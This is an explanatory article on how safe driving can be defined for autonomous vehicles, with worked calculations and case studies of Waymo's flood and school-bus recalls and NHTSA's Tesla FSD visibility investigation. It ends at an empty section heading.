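# Defining safe driving for autonomous vehicles: weather, social norms and unusual road situations

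## What an automated driving system does and what "safe" can mean

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle that software can drive without a person at the wheel. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Waymo, a leading operator owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had 3,000 vehicles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

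Anyone who builds, tests or licenses an automated vehicle needs a criterion for good driving. Human drivers manage without a complete one. A driving test checks a few skills, traffic law covers the common situations, and courts resolve some of the others after something has gone wrong. Developers of driving software have to decide far more in advance, and they have to account for changing conditions. A speed that is safe on a dry road may be reckless on a wet one, and a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light.

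### How the car drives

Engineers usually divide driving into four steps. In perception, the software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a map of nearby objects and their positions and speeds. In prediction, it estimates where those objects may be over the next few seconds. In planning, it selects a path and a speed. Finally, the car acts by steering, braking or accelerating. The system repeats this cycle many times a second. The driving policy is the part of the system that decides what the car does next, given what it perceives. Some newer systems merge several steps in a single neural network, but the division still helps engineers trace mistakes. For example, a planner with a rule about obeying police officers can't apply it if perception misses the officer.

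The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, and ISO, the international standards body. Their *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed and watching the road, but not choosing the destination.

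The same document sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the technology only supports a driver, who does the rest of the driving and supervises throughout. The name of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" has at times confused people, because the system requires constant human supervision (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The term ADS applies from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 system might drive by itself in a freeway traffic jam but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless robotaxi, needs no one to take over as long as it stays within stated limits. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

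SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles that designers intend for the human and the machine, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Likewise, a Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system, although the levels are easily mistaken for grades of quality.

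The stated limits make up the ADS's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) takes its definition from European Union rules, under which an ODD can restrict the environment, the area, the time of day and the kind of road or traffic. A robotaxi's ODD might cover the surface streets of one city and exclude snow. With older machines, a person usually had to stay within such limits, such as a pilot who declines to fly into a storm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that a driverless car has to do this itself. It must detect that it has left its ODD, perhaps because of an unexpected downpour, and then respond acceptably in conditions it wasn't designed to handle.

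When an ADS cannot continue, regulations require it to stop the vehicle in a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, among them flash ice, local fog, roadworks with special signals and a lost radio connection. They stress that the term means the least risky state available in the situation, which is not necessarily safe. A car stopped on a hard shoulder and a car stopped in the middle lane of a tunnel may both be in a minimal risk condition. European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave this state only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

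Before it comes to that, the car can request remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere gives advice but does not steer. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the exchange as mostly questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may send a question about which lane they close, and the agent answers after looking at the camera feeds. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path. Waymo's February 2026 letter to a US senator, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), adds that the ADS keeps control while it waits, that an answer takes seconds, and that the ADS can reject the advice. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for the whole fleet.

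Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the seven companies that the senator questioned would disclose how often its cars receive human help, so that help may account for an unknown part of any reported driverless performance.

In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, together with a remedy. In a software recall, the remedy is new code, which a robotaxi company can install across its fleet without taking the cars to a garage. In June 2024, for example, Waymo recalled 672 cars after one of them hit a pole, to make such collisions less likely (Fortune, 2025).

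### Results, behaviour and process

People who call an automated car safe may mean that it crashes rarely (a criterion of results), that it drives as a good driver would (behaviour), or that its makers built and checked it properly (process). Slides by RAND, an American research institute, include examples of evidence for such claims: a fatal crash rate per 100 million vehicle miles, a rate of hard braking per million miles, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

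Judging safety by results is appealing because everybody wants fewer deaths and injuries, and the standard applies however the car achieves them. But it works only after the fact, it takes a great many miles before rare events such as deaths show up in the data, and it needs a fair human baseline for the same kind of road. Past results may also stop predicting future ones. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that one bad software update could undo a statistical advantage over human drivers. A total also doesn't show who bears the remaining harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves all road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would still refuse to call that result acceptable, despite the much lower total.

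A criterion of behaviour applies to a single manoeuvre and compares what the car did with what a good driver would have done in the same place. British law makes this kind of comparison, with "careful and competent" human drivers as its benchmark. Engineers can apply such a criterion on a test track before any crash has happened, and it gives them more direct guidance than a crash rate does. However, someone has to decide what the good driver would do, and good drivers disagree about unusual cases, where developers most need an answer.

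Under a process criterion, safety depends on whether the engineers identified the hazards, tested the remedies, and set up a way to learn from failures. A regulator can apply this criterion before the car carries passengers, but meeting it does not guarantee a safe outcome. Even a careful team may overlook a situation, and its safety case will then not cover it.

A vehicle can meet one criterion and fail another, as recalls show. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for a particular behaviour or design flaw that it can link to a pattern of losses, and that it has not historically weighed whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. A fleet could therefore crash much less than human drivers do and still have a defect that calls for a recall. In a companion paper, Koopman and Widen conclude that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including a better risk record than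 human drivers under comparable conditions, no negligent driving, and conformity with industry standards. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how well a vehicle must do on each criterion.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Engineering standards are an obvious place to look for that threshold. The central one for cars, ISO 26262, deals with failures in electrical and electronic systems. It defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Koopman and Widen set out the definitions behind that phrase. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which is behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.

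*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the probability of harm down further, into how often the source of a hazard appears, how long the vehicle operates where it could hurt someone, and how likely it is that the dangerous event can still be controlled. Engineers can estimate all three from tests and field data.

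Under the remaining definition, a risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The threshold for acceptable risk therefore depends on the context and on what a society finds morally acceptable. For example, the same small chance of hitting a cyclist might be tolerable when the car is making way for an ambulance but not when it is saving its passenger half a minute. The definition doesn't set the threshold or settle whose moral concepts are valid where people disagree, so even engineers who had estimated the risk of a manoeuvre perfectly could not tell from the definition alone whether the vehicle is safe.

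This is probably unavoidable in a standard for use in many countries, but somebody still has to choose a value. *Managing Inherent Risk (2026)*, a paper on the concept of risk in defence systems, describes a "translation gap" between society's moral concepts and criteria that engineers can use. It adds that society may not accept a system even if it meets its risk criterion.

Legislators have not reliably closed the gap. Nolte and colleagues distinguish an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is. They found both in a single German ordinance on automated driving. Some of its clauses forbid any danger to life and limb, a requirement no moving vehicle could meet. Another permits the level of risk typical of local traffic, and another requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human driving. They favour the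 relative notion because a car that avoids every risk provides little transport.

The companion standard ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a breakdown, caused for example by a sensor's limited range or a situation missing from the specification. It uses the same definition of safety, so it also leaves T unspecified.

### A van in the lane

An example shows how much can depend on context. An automated car is driving on a two-lane street with a solid centre line, and a delivery van is stopped in its lane. The car can wait behind the van or cross the line to pass it.

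Waiting behind a double-parked vehicle carries a lower risk of a head-on crash than passing it, but it blocks the street. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a San Francisco passenger describes sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that road rules can conflict, since a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A human would go round the parked vehicle, and Waymo's cars now do so too. In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code (*Lines and lane markings on the road*) already allows a driver to cross a solid white line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear.

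How much road has to be clear? Suppose the car needs 25 metres in the opposite lane to get past and does it at 5 metres per second, which takes 5 seconds. In that time an oncoming car at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) covers 67 metres. The two will just miss each other if they start 92 metres apart. A cautious designer would add enough room for the other driver to stop in case the manoeuvre goes wrong, about 23 metres on a dry road. In general the clear distance D is

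D = L + uL/v + s

where L is the distance travelled in the opposite lane, v the car's speed, u the speed of oncoming traffic and s its stopping distance. Here D comes to 115 metres. If a bend hides the road beyond 125 metres and nothing is in view, the car may go.

If it rains, stopping distances are at least double those on a dry road, according to The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*. With s at 46 metres, D rises to 138 metres. The bend is in the same place and the street is still empty, but the car should now wait, or creep forward until it can see further. If an oncoming car appears at, say, 100 metres, passing is wrong in both wet and dry weather.

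What it means when another driver slows down also depends on local habits. In some towns, oncoming drivers slow down to let others through a narrow gap, and a car that doesn't take its turn holds up traffic in both directions. In other towns, a driver who slows down is more likely to be looking for a parking space, though the automated car's sensors may record exactly the same deceleration.

Then a police officer steps out and waves. If the wave means "come through", the officer may be holding the oncoming traffic out of sight beyond the bend, and the calculation no longer determines whether the car should go. If it means "stay back", the car should wait even if the road is empty.

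Much of this could be written down in advance, including the exception to the line rule (already in the British text), the formula, the doubling for rain and the principle that a police officer's directions outrank road markings. A company could also set how long a car waits before it asks for remote assistance. Local habits are harder to write down because they change and no authority publishes a list, though developers could record some of them city by city.

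The difficulty in writing down rules for driving is mostly in interpreting the scene. The van may be making a delivery, or it may be the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, in which case passing it would be a serious mistake. The person waving may be an officer or somebody greeting a friend, and the wave may be for another driver. Software generally learns such distinctions from examples. Koopman and Widen warn that if too few examples include people in yellow clothing, a system may fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic, or even to detect the person at all.

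The formula also depends on a judgement about how much of the oncoming driver's stopping distance to add. Adding half instead of all of it would let the vehicle pass more vans, at a somewhat higher risk, and ISO 26262 does not specify which margin is reasonable.

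## A flooded road in San Antonio: when weather changes what is safe

In the delivery van example, rain only lengthened the stopping distance, but it can also make a road impassable. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down for a flooded road and then drove into it.

Heavy rain fell that Monday, with 4.42 inches (11 cm) at the city's airport (WMMO, 2026). The empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and continued at a reduced speed, according to the recall report Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

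Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall the automated driving system in 3,791 vehicles that can drive without a person aboard. According to the report, the car "may slow but not stop" on "higher speed roadways" when it detects a flooded lane it may be unable to cross.

The vehicle's perception system therefore worked well enough to detect possible flooding, and the mistake came in planning. The report's field for the cause of the defect is blank. The software may have underestimated the water's depth or had no instruction to stop for water on that kind of road.

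### Puddles and floods

Slowing down is the right response to a puddle because it gives the tyres time to push the water aside and reach the road surface. At high speed they ride up onto a film of water and lose their grip. The danger depends mostly on the car's speed, which the driving policy controls.

The danger in a flood depends mostly on the depth of the water and the strength of the current. Water pushes a car upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water the car displaces. If the underside of a car measures 8 square metres, each centimetre the water rises above it takes about 80 kg off the tyres, as long as little leaks in. A 2,200 kg car of that size would float when the water reached about 28 cm above its underside. A current could push it sideways well before then, because grip falls with the weight on the tyres. Driving slowly doesn't prevent the car from floating or being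 pushed sideways, and it keeps the car in the current for longer.

Depth is also hard to judge from the surface. Water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current (Miami Herald, 2026). If careful drivers can't tell how deep the water is, they stop before reaching it and turn round.

Why would the defect be limited to faster roads? The recall report doesn't explain, but one plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the water is impassable. Let H be the harm from driving into impassable water, and C the harm from stopping for water that the car could have crossed. Stopping is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

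p > C/(C + H)

If H is 99 times C, the car should stop whenever p is above 1%. On a fast road, traffic from behind is more likely to hit a stationary car. If that makes C five times as large, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. At a p of 3%, the car would stop on a side street but slow down and keep going on a 40 mph road.

This is a guess about Waymo's software, though it fits the defect. Weighing the two harms is acceptable, and human drivers do something similar, but the result depends heavily on the values chosen for H and C.

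### A speed suited to conditions

Traffic law deals with weather mainly through speed. Texas law forbids driving faster than is reasonable and prudent in the circumstances and requires drivers to slow down for hazards such as bad weather, but it doesn't name a speed for a wet road. Britain's Highway Code comes closer to something an engineer could use. Its Rule 126 tells drivers to go no faster than lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. As a formula, this is roughly

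vt + v²/(2μg) ≤ d

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and d the distance that the driver can see to be clear.

Weather affects both μ and d. Take a reaction time of one second and a clear view of 40 metres. With μ at 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, the highest permissible speed is about 39 mph. If rain halves the friction, it falls to 30 mph, and if fog then halves the view as well, to 20 mph. (Wet roads also lengthen the safe following distance in formulas such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for the same reason.)

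For an automated car, d is the distance at which its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle, which may differ from the distance at which a person would see it. Low sun can wash out a camera image, and raindrops and fog scatter a lidar's laser pulses. Radar is less affected by these conditions but gives a coarser picture. The car also has to estimate μ before it needs to brake hard, when it may have little evidence beyond how the road looks and the weather report.

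A speed rule of this kind works for rain and fog, where some positive speed is safe, but it works for a flood only if the software treats the edge of the water as the end of the clear road. The car in San Antonio slowed down for the conditions, as the law requires, but it should have stopped.

### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo's interim remedy was to narrow the ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which its cars were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Nolte and colleagues divide risk into components, and this remedy reduces one of them, how often a car meets the hazard. It does not make the situation easier to control once the car is there.

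A considerable advantage of narrowing the ODD is that it is quick. Waymo applied the change to all the affected vehicles on the day of the incident, without first having to improve the software's judgement of water. However, in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. As of early December 2026, neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published that report.

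Such limits work only if someone knows about the flood before the car gets there. On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC 2026) that these alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

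One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo during the storm, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and it took 5 to 10 minutes to get out. Finally, it took the right-hand lane under a bridge and got stuck, although the water was shallower on the left and other cars were getting through there.

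Knudsen said that a customer service agent had to reverse the car manually on two of these occasions. This appears to conflict with Waymo's position that its remote staff only advise, although a passenger may not be able to tell whether an agent is driving the car remotely or the car is following a path the agent proposed.

Her account also suggests a different fault from the one in the recall. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she told a television station the car did not slow as much as she expected before it hit the water. If so, the car either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless, and a better rule about when to stop would not have helped. Waymo said that only one of its vehicles in Atlanta needed recovery, while "a handful" of others were held up for a time.

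By 21 May, Waymo had also paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called a pause the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather", because the rest of the world has to function in it too.

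### A storm in San Francisco

In November, Waymo drew complaints for the opposite mistake. It had tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At about 10:20 that morning, one of the remaining cars stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. The car blocked one of the few passable lanes and worsened the traffic jam, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). A witness who filmed it said that lane was the shallowest of the flooded ones.

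The San Antonio car was right to stop for water of unknown depth, so calling this a simple failure would be harsh. The car may have lacked a way to use the evidence that human drivers rely on, such as whether other vehicles are getting through. Human drivers also misjudge floods. At around 10:35, the fire department rescued two people from cars stranded elsewhere in the city.

Another passenger that morning had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, Barmann writes, on a ride between two districts of the city. The car had pulled over about ten times because of flooded streets, and the passenger could no longer reach customer support. Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m. A pause stops new rides, but a car already on the road still needs a dry route or a safe place to stop, and a safe place can be hard to find, as the Atlanta car park shows. Storms also create many requests for help at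 once.

Five days later Waymo acted before the rain came, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to forecasts of a severe storm, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, so the company held its cars to much the same standard as a prudent resident, though that standard would be far too strict on an ordinary wet day.

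### Noticing that the cameras cannot see

These limits work only if a person or part of the system detects that conditions have become too bad. NHTSA is investigating possible failures to do this in vehicles using Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. At that time, the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

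FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the camera view has degraded. This is hard because a camera blinded by glare may show no car ahead, much as it would on an empty road.

By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In some, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been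 more than nine.

A late alert is little use even to an attentive driver. At 60 mph a car travels 27 metres per second, and the Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 73 metres on a dry road. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert almost three seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier on a wet road.

NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in more depth. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. The agency has also narrowed its focus from whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility, its question in 2024, to whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

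In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how much time passes between when the view is first obscured, when the system recognises this and when it alerts the driver, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla has said publicly that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and NHTSA asked the company to compare this statement with the system's designed and demonstrated capabilities. Waymo can keep its cars off the road in bad weather, but with FSD the driver makes that decision and needs an accurate idea of what the system can handle.

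More warnings would not necessarily make the system safer. If an alert sounds at every patch of glare, drivers may learn to ignore it, and if the car brakes each time, traffic behind may hit it. So NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more cases of poor visibility. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have closed the investigation or announced a recall from it.

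## Stopped school buses in Austin: a clear law that depends on reading the scene

Texas law leaves drivers to judge a safe speed in bad weather, but its rule on school buses is explicit. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* explains that drivers must stop for a stopped bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on its side) extended, and wait until the bus moves again. They may also go once the signals are off or the bus driver waves them on. The rule covers traffic in both directions unless a median or barrier divides the road, and a turn lane doesn't count as a divider. Software that has trouble only with vague rules should handle stopped school buses well.

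Waymo's cars in Austin received at least 24 citations for passing stopped school buses in the 2025–26 school year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

### A feature for keeping out of the way

The case that drew NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

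Cameras on Austin Independent School District (ISD) buses record vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo doing this, but the district found violations when it reviewed its video after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations.

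Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software also has features that keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. After the change, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

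A driver should wait for a bus that is loading children and make way for one that is trying to leave. The flashing lights show which of these applies, so a human driver would rarely notice a conflict. In Waymo's software, a prediction about the bus's next move could outweigh the lights. The fix changed the software so that making way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

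This fault probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first of the district's 19 videos to 19 August, which was before the release existed. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

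### The update and the recall

Waymo installed the corrected software in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it told the district by letter that updates were in place. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), reported five violations since that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

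These five violations don't show that the update failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last violation was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update. The violations FOX 7 Austin lists on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January are stronger evidence of failure, because every car had the update by then.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would pause during school bus hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to pause but filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall's remedy was the software update that the cars already had.

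### 12 January 2026

The best account of a later violation is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which reconstructs the incident partly from video. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turn lane and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The first vehicle to approach from the opposite direction was an empty Waymo.

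Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

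The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause, contrary to the trade magazine headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The investigation began on 23 January, according to Education Week, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have published it.

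The agent's answer was wrong, but the car's software also fell short. It perceived enough for the car to stop, but apparently could not establish, in daylight, that the car was facing a school bus with its signals on, or it would not have needed to send the agent a question. Waymo had already collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to their signals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

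The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". The video may have been poor, or the agent may have misunderstood the question, which covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the agent thought the answer to either part was no.

The software also accepted the answer, although Waymo's letter to Senator Markey stated that it can reject an agent's advice. How much should one answer count? Let p be the probability, on the car's own evidence, that the signals are active, and e the proportion of such questions that agents get wrong. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

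pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If p is 90% and e is 2%, the result is about 16%. If the car's evidence were evenly balanced, with p at 50%, the result would still be 2%. Both exceed the 1% threshold from the flood example, so if the harms are in the same ratio, the Waymo should have stayed where it was.

These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published its agents' error rate. But waiting for a school bus usually causes little delay because most stops are short. Once the bus drove away, the car would no longer have needed an answer. If the bus turned out to be parked, the car could have queried an agent again after a minute or two.

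The other drivers may have contributed too. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, states that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo's question. But the NTSB gives only the order of events, so the other drivers may have influenced the software, the agent, both or neither.

The four cars that passed the bus could have suggested that its signals were off, but this was weak evidence because human drivers pass school buses illegally so often. In a national survey, 101,334 school bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes on a single day of the 2025–26 school year, more than one for every two buses (School Transportation News' *Illegal school bus passing numbers indicate decrease still too many*). Other drivers' behaviour can be useful evidence, as on the flooded street in San Francisco, but software that learns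 what is normal from surrounding traffic could also learn to pass school buses illegally.

### Checking whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

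Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, but this is a count and not a rate, so it doesn't show whether the update helped. The district recorded 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. If the update had halved that rate, another 30 school weeks would still have produced about 22 violations, and most of the total would have come after the update. Outsiders can't work out how the rate changed because NHTSA has kept its totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

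Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. In Austin, where every school bus has cameras, several months without a citation while school is in session would be good evidence of progress. It would be weaker evidence in Atlanta, where Koopman notes that reports depend on somebody seeing the car.

The remedy may also have fixed the fault it was written for but left others in place. In the fault described in the recall report, the car moves because its software predicts that the car is blocking the bus. On 12 January, a car moved after a human gave it false information about the signals. Changing the priority between waiting and making way would not prevent the January error, because the false information would lead the software to stop treating the bus as one it had to wait for. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the incidents after the update,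 but as of early December it does not appear to have reached a conclusion.

### Are the cars better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). It has also pointed out that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but that overall measure doesn't show how often the cars stop for school buses.

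The district's main objection is that the violations kept happening. "The Waymos were not learning", Travis Pickford, assistant chief of its police department, told The Texas Tribune. He told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 citations were few compared with the more than 7,000 the district had issued in all. But about 98% of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second.

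This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. A fleet encounters stopped school buses every school day, while an individual driver may encounter one only occasionally, so even a very careful fleet is more likely to get a second citation. But Waymo can correct every car at once, so a repeated violation after a correction is more worrying than a violation by another human driver.

School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports that one in 263 ordinary vehicles in the Austin area had illegally passed a school bus, compared with one in four Waymos, a rate about 65 times as high. But a robotaxi spends much of the day on city streets, while many of the area's 2.1 million vehicles may hardly ever encounter one of the district's buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Both figures are evidence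 against Waymo's claim, but neither is precise enough to refute it.

A fair test would measure how often vehicles that reached a school bus with active signals, and had room to pass, stopped and stayed stopped. It should leave out vehicles stuck behind another stopped car, since their drivers had no choice. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published the answer. The district's cameras might provide the rate for human drivers on the same streets if someone also counted the drivers who stopped. The national survey can't provide that rate because it records only violations.

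A few hundred to a few thousand encounters without a violation could be enough to show that Waymo does better than human drivers. If a fleet handles n independent encounters without a violation, its true violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If human drivers pass illegally in 1% of encounters, Waymo would need 300 clean encounters, and if they do so in 0.1%, it would need 3,000. The encounters would have to be with the current software, because the August 2025 release introduced a fault into cars that already had a long driving record. Koopman argues that if the failures were new, the earlier miles had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses.

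Even an accurate rate would not settle how dangerous each violation is. Waymo notes in its recall report that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, and that no collisions occurred. A car that watches in every direction may well be safer than a distracted driver. But a bus can hide a child from the sensors too, and a car that passes the bus, unlike one that stays stopped, has to detect the child in time. At 20 mph on a dry road, a car needs almost 6 metres to stop even if it brakes instantly, so it could not stop for a child who ran out closer than that.

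The district also asked Waymo to take all its cars off Austin's streets during school bus hours, about eight hours a day, which it couldn't have asked of ordinary motorists. Waymo could have done this. Koopman mentions less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid school buses. A full pause would have prevented violations by Waymo's cars, but some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses. The net effect of a pause on students' safety therefore depends on the same missing comparison.

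## Closed freeway lanes and police directions in California

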